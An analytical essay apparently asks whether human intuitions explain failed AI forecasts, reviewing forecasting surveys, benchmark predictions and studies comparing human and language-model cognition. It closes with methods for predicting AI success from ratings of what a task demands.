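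This is a strong argument against a precise date, but it isn't evidence of a psychological bias. Someone could choose a biological anchor for lack of a better one, knowing that machines may work differently. Better algorithms have also reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance. A forecaster who uses the brain as an anchor therefore has to predict those improvements as well, and she can't infer their pace from measurements of the brain.

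## Have forecasts of AI gone wrong because of human intuitions?

Some forecasters who were wrong about AI explained their reasoning, which shows that human intuitions shaped their forecasts. Most failed forecasts give only a number or a date, and several other explanations fit them about as well as human intuitions do. Forecasters have also both overestimated and underestimated AI, so a bias that only makes AI look weaker than it is can't explain all the failed forecasts.

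### Forecasts that were too high

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and his colleagues had already written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. A person who can prove theorems can usually learn office work too, and Simon may have inferred that the same was true of machines, much as someone might trust a chatbot because of its exam marks. But he also had a theory that people think by manipulating symbols, much as his programs did. If the theory had been right, most of the remaining work might have been engineering. His mistake may therefore have been about how people think, rather than an assumption that the same tasks are hard for machines and people.

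Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Programs did become good at spotting particular diseases in scans, but hospitals still need radiologists, who also decide which scan a patient needs and discuss the result with other doctors. A person who reads scans well can normally do these things too. Hinton may have assumed the same of a machine, or he may have forgotten about the rest of the job.

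### Forecasts that were too low

The clearest case of a human intuition misleading a forecaster is about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and would be as temperamental as a person. He reasoned that a machine would need what he thought people need. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

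Modern forecasting tournaments record predictions as probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject-matter experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

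| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Gold-level score in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because the same advances in language models helped with all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The forecasters were badly wrong about how fast language models would improve, but this is closer to one mistake than to four.

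The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel had a similar surprise. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a late-2025 survey that asked the panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025.

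A reader pointed out under the post that this set has only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, each of the top four models had solved one, so the 14% forecast meant going from one problem to two. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The reader also noted that earlier models had together solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two to that total.

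In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

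Forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark scores, though. In December 2024, the forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025 that were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. This is only one person's record, but many people in the field would expect the reverse.

### Dates that moved later

Forecasts of when AI will reach a broad level of ability can also move later. In spring 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, the crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that "weakly general AI" would arrive around 2026. By July 2026, the forecast had moved to August 2028. The question requires one system to pass several specific tests, including one on an old video game, so the date could have moved partly because nobody has put a single system through all of them.

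*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) followed 49 researchers who predicted, in both 2016 and 2019, when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. This was probably the wrong direction, because large language models were about to improve dramatically.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh on a historical habit of predicting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years. A forecaster with this habit moves the date back a year every year. The large surveys of AI researchers haven't shown this pattern so far, since their main date has come much closer. But the latest survey, from December 2024, put it 18 years ahead, which is within that range. If it is still about 18 years ahead in 2030, this habit will be a better explanation of the forecasts than it is now.

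### How the question changes the answer

The research project AI Impacts has run these surveys since 2016. It asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they will be able to do every occupation. The next table shows when researchers thought the chance of each would reach 50%. The dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest survey.

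| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date for all tasks, let alone half a century later. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) calls the two questions logically equivalent. According to the paper on the latest survey, it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording probably contribute. Human intuitions about jobs may play a part, if "occupation" makes people think of a nurse or a judge and "task" makes them think of something a computer might do.

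AI Impacts also asks each question in two ways. Half of the respondents estimate how likely the milestone is within a fixed number of years. The others estimate the year by which its probability will reach a fixed level, such as 50%. Consistent beliefs would produce the same dates either way, but the fixed-years version tends to produce later ones. The choice of version can also affect whether opinion seems to have changed. Among the 49 researchers whose date moved from 2062 to 2076, the change was statistically significant for the fixed-years version (p = 0.03) but not for the other (p = 0.86).

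The summary then depends on which answers are combined. The 2023 survey is usually reported as giving a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and suggests reporting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A reader could easily take these for the views of two different groups. Changes between surveys are more informative than any single date because the questions have stayed nearly identical, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains.

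Forecasts also depend on who answers the survey. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected machines to do all tasks in 30 years, and those from North America expected it in 74. Only 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted that year responded, and about 10% did in 2024. The latest survey sampled people who had published at six major venues, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Researchers at those companies may know more about what is coming, or may be more inclined to believe in it.

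The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows how hard it is to compare surveys. Its AGI question covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. In these respects, it sets an easier target than doing every task more cheaply than a person. Yet its median expert gave a later date, 2050, for when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

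The same institute had to reword one of its results after criticism. As *Introducing LEAP* (2025) recounts, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI best matched a scenario of rapid progress. This differs from giving rapid progress a 23% chance, because an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would call almost any outcome rapid would give the same answer.

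### Expecting too much help

Forecasts of what AI can do have recently tended to be too low, but people often overestimate how much using it will help. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on others. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased the time by 19%.

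The tools dated from early 2025, and METR tried to repeat the trial with newer ones. In February 2026 it reported that returning developers now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval included zero. Many developers had also withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. This probably removed some of the tasks where AI helps most, so METR considered the new estimate unreliable and changed the design. The slowdown therefore doesn't show how current tools perform. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times, since they reported those impressions after doing the work.

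In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on much simpler tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or adding 27 and 56. One group of participants predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them with or without a chatbot. People predicted that the chatbot would save 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easier versions, it made people ten seconds slower.

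They predicted the time without AI quite accurately (99 seconds, against an actual 93.7), but they predicted 43.3 seconds with AI when the task took 86.2. Writing the prompt alone took 48.7 seconds, longer than they had predicted for the whole task, and people then had to read the answer.

Human projection doesn't explain this well. When participants imagined help from another person, they expected to save only about 11 seconds, so they weren't treating the chatbot as a human helper. They seem to have thought about how fast the machine works and forgotten their own part in using it. Using AI didn't correct this mistake. People assigned to use it on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone, and they were more convinced that it saved time.

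### Rival explanations

Human projection has at least four competitors, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Human projection | Forecasts are too low for tasks people find hard and too high for tasks people find easy |
| Underestimated exponential growth | Forecasts are too low for anything that keeps multiplying, including revenue, and get worse further ahead |
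| Unclear definitions | Answers change with the wording, but forecasts of precisely defined results are fairly good |
| Incentives | Errors favour the forecaster's interests and shrink when accuracy pays |
| Unpredictable investment | Forecasts would have been about right if the forecaster had known how much companies would spend |

The 2022 tournament offers some support for human projection. Both groups were least surprised by the result on QuALITY, a reading test that most people can pass if they have enough time, and most surprised by the result on the mathematics olympiad, which hardly anyone can pass. But there were only four results, and the probabilities they gave also depend on how well AI was already doing on each test and how much its score rose, so the order could easily have another cause.

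Exponential growth is hard to imagine. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 16 after four years, but someone who expects it to gain 1 every year will predict 5. The panel forecast that METR's horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by the end of December. That means doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. At the faster recent pace of doubling every three and a half months, the horizon would reach nearly eight hours. The panel seems to have taken exponential growth into account, but it may have relied on an old growth rate.

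The median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028. If the horizon gained the same number of hours each month as in their forecast for 2026, it would reach eight hours in the summer of 2028. The median expert said 2030, which implies even slower growth. These are medians for separate questions, so individual forecasters may not have assumed linear growth. They may also have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But these forecasts are what we would expect if people found continued doubling hard to believe, whether or not they were comparing AI with human abilities. The blogger's low forecast for revenue also fits this explanation, because revenue isn't a task that people find hard or easy.

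Growth can't explain the errors of Simon or Hinton, who expected too much. The tournament's participants were much too low about AI, but they also overestimated green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. At least some of their errors therefore don't need an explanation specific to AI. Across all 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could score, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extends the current trend, or even one that predicts no change.

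Unclear definitions best explain the gap between tasks and occupations, but they can't explain why superforecasters gave an olympiad gold only a 2.3% chance, since a gold medal is clearly defined.

The effect of incentives on forecasts is harder to judge. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders need to attract investors and staff, so they benefit when people believe that their technology will soon be extremely powerful. But they have also seen models that the public hasn't. Both self-interest and inside knowledge would lead them to forecast earlier dates, and only the outcome can show which mattered more. It is difficult to see what the tournament's participants would have gained by making their forecasts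 too low.

Investment could account for many errors at once. If companies spend far more than anyone expected, models will beat forecasts in mathematics, reading and programming alike, whatever people find difficult. This fits the tournament results well. It may also fit the largest change in the AI Impacts surveys, when the forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks moved 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between those surveys and set off a rush of spending, whereas researchers' ideas about what people find hard can't have changed much in a year. But ChatGPT also talked like a person, and people who project human abilities onto machines would expect much more from one that did.

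One could add many other biases to the list. Davies and Roy-Stang argue in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025) that people may judge AI by the examples that come to mind most easily, or neglect how often similar projects succeeded in the past. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that neglecting past success rates could make people either underestimate or overestimate how hard it is to build advanced AI, so neither error is enough to show that this bias caused it. They propose experiments to test for such biases in people's views of AI, which would be more useful than attributing past mistakes to them.

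I think growth and investment best explain the recent errors about benchmarks, while human intuition best explains Hofstadter's error. Simon's and Hinton's errors could have several causes.

### Would psychologists do better?

If human intuitions distort forecasts, studying those intuitions may not be enough to correct for them. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared 640 behavioural scientists' predictions about their own field, from five studies, with those of very simple rules, such as assuming that an intervention does nothing. The scientists never did clearly better than the rules, and they often did worse.

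In one study, practitioners predicted that 53 nudges would produce an average of about 2.5 extra gym visits a week. The nudges produced one extra visit every six weeks. In another, psychologists expected 54% of published studies to produce the same result when repeated, but only 32% did.

The scientists' forecasts were not only biased but also varied widely. In a study of text messages encouraging flu vaccination, they expected on average that 4.5 more people per hundred would get vaccinated, and the true figure was 2.1. Their average was off by 2.4, only slightly worse than a forecast of zero, which was off by 2.1. But individual forecasts varied so much that their average squared error was 64, compared with 5 for a forecast of zero. Averaging the forecasts would have helped a great deal here, but much less in the gym study, where nearly everyone was too optimistic.

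In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues tested forecasts of larger social changes. In the spring of 2020, they asked 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, whether things like depression, trust and loneliness would rise or fall in the United States during the pandemic. After six months, the scientists had the direction right 50.5% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. They did well on depression (89% correct) and badly on loneliness (17%). Members of the public did about as well overall.

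Neither study included questions about AI, and the questions in both were hard. Bowen points out that researchers rarely run experiments whose results are obvious. A psychologist might still be good at spotting a hidden assumption in someone else's forecast of AI, even if she couldn't make a better forecast herself. But her expertise alone is little reason to trust the dates she predicts.

People who study biases may overestimate how much human projection contributed to failed forecasts of AI. The scientists in Bowen's data tended to make a similar mistake, overestimating how much psychological effects matter. For instance, economists expected people to score 71 fewer points in a key-pressing task if their pay came two weeks late, but the delay lowered scores by only 25 points.

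### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could ask the same people to forecast AI's scores on many precisely defined tasks, chosen so that some are easy for people and others are hard. They would match the tasks on AI's current score and its recent rate of improvement. Suppose AI now scores 20% on two tasks and reaches 60% on both a year later. If forecasters predicted 70% for the human-easy task and 40% for the human-hard one, that would be strong evidence of human projection. If they predicted 40% for both, they would have underestimated progress without being misled by human difficulty. With enough tasks, the researchers could estimate

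actual score - forecast = a + b × human difficulty + c × recent growth + d × unexpected spending

If human projection explains the forecast errors, b should be above zero, because AI would beat the forecasts by more on tasks that people find harder. If b is close to zero and c or d is large, growth or investment is the better explanation.

Forecasters would also predict how much companies will spend, and what scores they would expect if companies spent half or twice that amount. If the scores they forecast for the actual level of spending were accurate, any error in their main forecasts would come from mispredicting spending rather than from their intuitions about AI. Paying a random half of them for accuracy would test whether incentives affect the forecasts. Telling a random half how well people do on each task would test whether a task's difficulty for people affects the forecasts, although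 an effect could be harmless if the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI.

Existing forecasts could provide an easier first test. In 2016 the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave dates for 32 milestones, and expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. Those ten years have now passed, so somebody could check whether and when AI reached each milestone, measure how hard each one is for ordinary people, and see whether the milestones AI reached earlier than forecast were mostly the ones people find hard.

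## When is human cognition a good guide to AI?

Human cognition is a good guide to AI when we compare averages over many familiar tasks and give the person and the system similar tools and enough time. It is a much poorer guide to whether a system will get one particular answer right. We should expect some resemblance between people and language models, since the models learn from text people wrote, developers train them further on people's ratings of their answers, and users mostly give them work that people do.

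How closely image models resemble human cognition can depend heavily on human data. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* compared models' uncertainty about which two of three pictures were most alike with the time people took to decide. For comparisons between broad categories, the two were almost unrelated, with correlations between -0.01 and 0.18. The correlations rose to about 0.5 after the models were trained further to match human judgements of similarity.

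### When beliefs get in the way of logic

People reason better when the right answer fits what they already believe, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, most people can see that this argument is invalid: "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors." If we replace "are professors" with "write essays", many people accept the argument, though it is equally invalid. In an older study by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

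In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models do this too. They gave people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2, newly written problems whose answers the models couldn't have memorised. People and all five models judged such arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed. Even among arguments of the same type, models tended to make more errors on the ones that people got wrong more often. On much simpler problems ("If puddles are bigger than seas, then..."), people and models both did well, and content had no detectable effect on accuracy.

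The resemblance was weaker on the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule to check is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but people often choose D and 3. Earlier studies found that many more people get it right when the rule is about the legal drinking age. Realistic rules helped both people and models in the new experiment, though for two of the models the benefit was only marginally significant. But the larger models did better than people, who as a group weren't significantly above chance. The mistakes also differed, as people tended to turn over the two cards that the rule mentions, while models did this less often and were more likely to turn over a card like F, which can't break the rule. Human results were therefore a good guide to which version would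 be easier for the models, but not to how well they would do or what mistakes they would make.

These models are now old, but the problem remains. SemEval-2026 Task 11 was a competition to build systems that judge such arguments by their logic alone. One entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports that there is still no simple and effective way to separate content from logic. Another, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), cites work that traced the effect to parts of a model that carry beliefs about the world and interfere with the parts that handle logic. Neither paper shows how strong the effect is in the best current models.

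Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for this effect. Models may copy mistakes that people make in writing, or they may develop the same tendency independently, because most of what people write is believable and favoring believable statements usually helps a model predict the next word. To find out which is right, researchers would have to change the training text and see whether the effect changes.

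### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues deliberately trained a model to resemble people. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts what a participant will do next from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices.

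The researchers scored Centaur by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice each person made. On people whose choices weren't in its training data, Centaur scored 0.44, ordinary Llama 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for the experiments 0.56. Since exp(-0.44) is 0.64, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur also beat Llama on new versions of familiar experiments and on logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of its extra training.

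Llama's score matters more for judging ordinary AI systems. Without any training on these experiments, it predicted people's choices almost as well as the specialised models did, so human text evidently contains a lot of information about how people choose. But a model that can predict human choices won't necessarily make the same choices itself, just as a good poker player can predict what a bad player will do without playing the same way.

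Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, make a related distinction between predicting behaviour and generating it. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times, and partway through the better machine becomes the worse one. She picks the first machine 55 times, then the second 45 times. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on 98 of the last 99 choices, but if it has to play by itself, it will keep choosing the first machine even after the second becomes better.

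When Centaur played a game like this by itself, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. The comparison here was with a simple learning model, not with people. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training, Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both predicting people and behaving like them. The two teams disagree about a game that was in its training. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do, whereas Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left.

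Other critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend enough on what a task is about. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four. This shows that a good prediction score is weak evidence that a model understands the task as a participant would. Centaur may still have learned something about the tasks, because its input included each participant's earlier choices and it predicted better with the real instructions.

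The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. In one of their tests, it repeated 256 digits perfectly, while most people manage about seven. They also argue that predicting behavior successfully doesn't explain it, and Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind. This is a serious objection to Centaur as psychology, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what an AI system will do, as long as the predictions hold up in new conditions.

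### A review of 363 articles

The broadest case for the resemblance is a review by Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*. They drew on 363 articles to compare people and AI on learning, pattern recognition, vision, mental load, memory, and reasoning. They conclude that both rely more on statistical patterns and approximation than on strict logic, and that both are prone to bias and distorted memories. They also list differences. For instance, people can often learn from a few examples, while AI systems usually need large amounts of data.

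The number of articles makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Tremblay and colleagues say that they aimed to support the case that human and AI cognition are very much alike, and that not all 363 articles compare people with AI directly. Many are about only one of the two. The review therefore doesn't show how often a comparison would find a resemblance, or how strong the resemblance would be.

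Its best argument is that sceptics often compare AI with an ideal reasoner who is consistent and always understands why an answer is right. Real people aren't like that, as the Wason task shows. A model's mistake is evidence that the model differs from people only if people wouldn't make the same mistake.

### Long thoughts

Reasoning models offer another way to compare people with AI, because we can count the tokens they write before answering. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues reported that models reason at greater length on problems that take people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 across seven kinds of reasoning task.

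People think harder about hard problems, but models may write more about them for a different reason. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, made one model reason for longer or shorter and found that its accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. They suspect that models write more about hard problems because their training data pairs hard problems with long solutions. If so, we can still use the length of the reasoning to identify which problems people find hard, but not to measure how much work the model needs to do.

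Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that the link between effort and success can be opposite in people and models. On visual puzzles, models resembled people in writing somewhat more about the puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But among people who tried the same puzzle, those who solved it had spent about 27% longer on it than those who failed, whereas among models, the ones that failed had written more. This contrast doesn't hold for every kind of reasoning. On one of the other tasks, correct attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two separately.

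Walter Quattrociocchi's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, in Scientific American, describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached similar ratings to people, but they justified them with patterns of language, while people appealed to facts and experience. These justifications don't establish his conclusion that the process behind the models' answers bears no resemblance to human reasoning, because a stated justification may not describe what produced the answer, in models or in people. A difference in process would still matter in unusual cases. If a respected newspaper fired its fact-checkers last week, a regular reader might notice, while a model relying on older text would give the newspaper its old rating.

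### Groups and single tasks

Suppose we rank 30 tasks by how hard people find them and divide them into three groups of ten. An AI succeeds on nine of the easiest ten, six of the middle ten and three of the hardest ten. Within each group, how hard people find a task has no relation to whether the AI succeeds.

The correlation between human difficulty and AI success is -1 across the three group averages, about -0.47 across the 30 individual tasks, and zero within any one group. All three figures describe the same AI, so a researcher who reports -1 and another who reports zero may seem to disagree when they don't.

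Someone who uses the AI for 100 tasks from the easy group can expect about ten mistakes, which helps her plan. But if she has time to check only half the answers and picks the tasks that people find hardest, she'll catch about five mistakes, no more than if she had picked at random.

Real tasks are rarely this extreme. Lampinen and colleagues found some relation among problems of the same type, and de Varda and colleagues reported correlations between single problems. But the relation was close to zero on the school mathematics problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used.

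### When should the analogy hold?

A simple model shows what a good human analogy depends on. Suppose each task has some difficulty that people and AI share, for example because it takes many steps, and some that is peculiar to each:

difficulty for people = shared part + human part

difficulty for AI = shared part + AI part

Let S, H and A be the variances of the shared, human and AI parts, and suppose that the parts are unrelated. If we average over groups of n tasks, where every task in a group has the same shared difficulty, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI is

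r = S/√((S + H/n)(S + A/n))

With S = 1 and H = A = 3, the correlation is 0.25 for single tasks and 0.91 for groups of 30. The analogy is therefore much more reliable for averages, where the peculiarities of single tasks mostly cancel out. This fits the strong trends that Zhou et al. and METR found across very wide ranges of difficulty.

Averaging doesn't help when a whole group of tasks shares a peculiarity. Tokenization, for instance, makes almost every spelling task harder for a language model. If two thirds of the AI part is shared by all the tasks in a group, the correlation for groups of 30 drops from 0.91 to 0.55. Similar tools and time matter for the same reason, because a missing calculator makes every long sum harder.

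The evidence is clearer for tools than for time. Centaur's 256 digits are one example, since the list was still in its context window. Time matters for some tasks. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested whether the way options are presented, such as with one already selected, sways AI agents. More reasoning made the strongest models less easily swayed, but for GPT-5 even a low level of reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal level. In Vankov and colleagues' experiment, though, longer reasoning made little difference on most tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two models from one family didn't change how closely their effort followed people's. More time may improve a model's answers without changing which problems are hard for it.

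The shared part should be largest for familiar tasks, since a model learns about these from people who do them. Some evidence supports this. Centaur did badly on the card-sorting test, which was new to it. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned for longer about made-up words that took people longer, in some experiments but not all. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such relation. However, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found such a relation when the task was to choose the best explanation for something, even after allowing for the length of the question.

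A familiar subject isn't enough, though. Most models got the car wash question wrong, even though it is about an everyday errand. It resembles common questions about whether a short trip is worth driving, but it has the opposite answer. So the analogy is safest when the task is familiar in the form given to the model, with no unusual detail that changes the answer.

### What it costs to discard the analogy

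As Dreyfuss and Raux noted, human difficulty provides a first guess about any task. In the example with 30 tasks, suppose someone knows only that the AI succeeds 60% of the time. His best guess is that it will succeed on every task, and he'll be right 60% of the time. Someone who also uses human difficulty, and guesses that the AI will fail only the tasks in the hard group, will be right 73% of the time, which is a real gain but still leaves her wrong about more than a quarter of the tasks.

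He could measure the AI's success at each kind of task instead, but he would need about 100 checked answers per kind to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points. For 50 kinds of task, that is 5,000 answers, and he might have to repeat much of the work for the next model. He can at least use a rough human analogy to choose which kinds to test first.

Human cognition also suggests what to look for in AI systems, as Millière and Rathkopf argued. Researchers tested models for content effects and susceptibility to nudges because psychologists had already found both in people.

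*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) had AI agents develop theories of human behaviour by running experiments on Centaur instead of on people. These theories predicted real people's behaviour better than the standard theories the agents started with, even though Centaur differs from people in known ways. This probably worked because the experiments stayed close to those in Centaur's training. The paper therefore recommends switching to human participants once the experiments move away from that training, or once the competing theories no longer make clearly different predictions.

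## What works better than intuition?

The most promising alternative to intuition for predicting how an AI system will do on an untried task is to describe what the task demands and learn from the system's past results which demands make it fail. Such predictors do well on familiar kinds of question and somewhat worse on unfamiliar ones. They probably beat people's guesses, though nobody seems to have tested both on the same questions. Finding out why a system fails requires other methods, such as using control conditions and examining the model's internals.

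### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

We can't tell from a model's average score on a mathematics test which problems it will get wrong. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict such mistakes from ratings of the problems. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. They also recorded separately how hard it is to get each answer by guessing. A question like the one about Maxi's chocolate might get a 4 for reasoning about other minds and a 0 for reasoning about quantities.

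The next step is to work out a model's ability on each scale. The researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(k × (demand - ability)))

Here k sets how steeply success falls, and ability is the level at which the model gets half the questions right. The formula is much like the one in item response theory, except that difficulty comes from written descriptions of each level instead of test-takers' results.

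Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, estimated from questions of which it got 62% right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would pull its average below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. This estimate also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, unlike those from indexes that estimate every model's ability together.

The scales can explain results that seem to contradict each other. In the version that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature*, a small DeepSeek reasoning model got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both supposedly test mathematical reasoning, yet the model looks good at it on one and bad at it on the other. Its ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, which is well above the 2 that a typical GSM8K problem demands but close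 to the 4 or 5 that a hard olympiad problem demands.

### Predicting one answer at a time

For the last step, the researchers trained a predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor uses a question's ratings and the model's results on other questions to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. The researchers compared this approach with two predictors that use the question's wording instead of its ratings.

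To score a predictor, pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gave the first question the higher probability. A coin toss would score 0.5, and so would a forecaster who gave every question the model's average. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

| What the predictor uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
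|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The full text, read by a small Llama model trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings have no advantage over a language model that only reads the question. They help most on new benchmarks, where the summary of the words does slightly worse than chance. The probabilities based on ratings were off by only about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. They are therefore more reliable for estimating how many answers in a large batch will be wrong than for predicting which ones.

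The averages conceal a larger drop for o1, the strongest model in the study. On new benchmarks, its prediction score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute o1's drop to a shortage of very hard questions. All 15 models are now old, and the shortage would presumably matter more for stronger ones, which would get even more of these questions right. The questions also range from date arithmetic, where GPT-4o got 99% right, to olympiad mathematics, where it got 34%. Prediction is usually easier across such a wide range than within one subject.

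Once the ratings exist, training a predictor on them takes four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama version. Producing the ratings takes much more work. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so rating everything by hand would have taken 2,900 to 5,800 hours. Using GPT-4o made the ratings affordable. *Scales++* (2025) uses such ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, which also saves money on testing.

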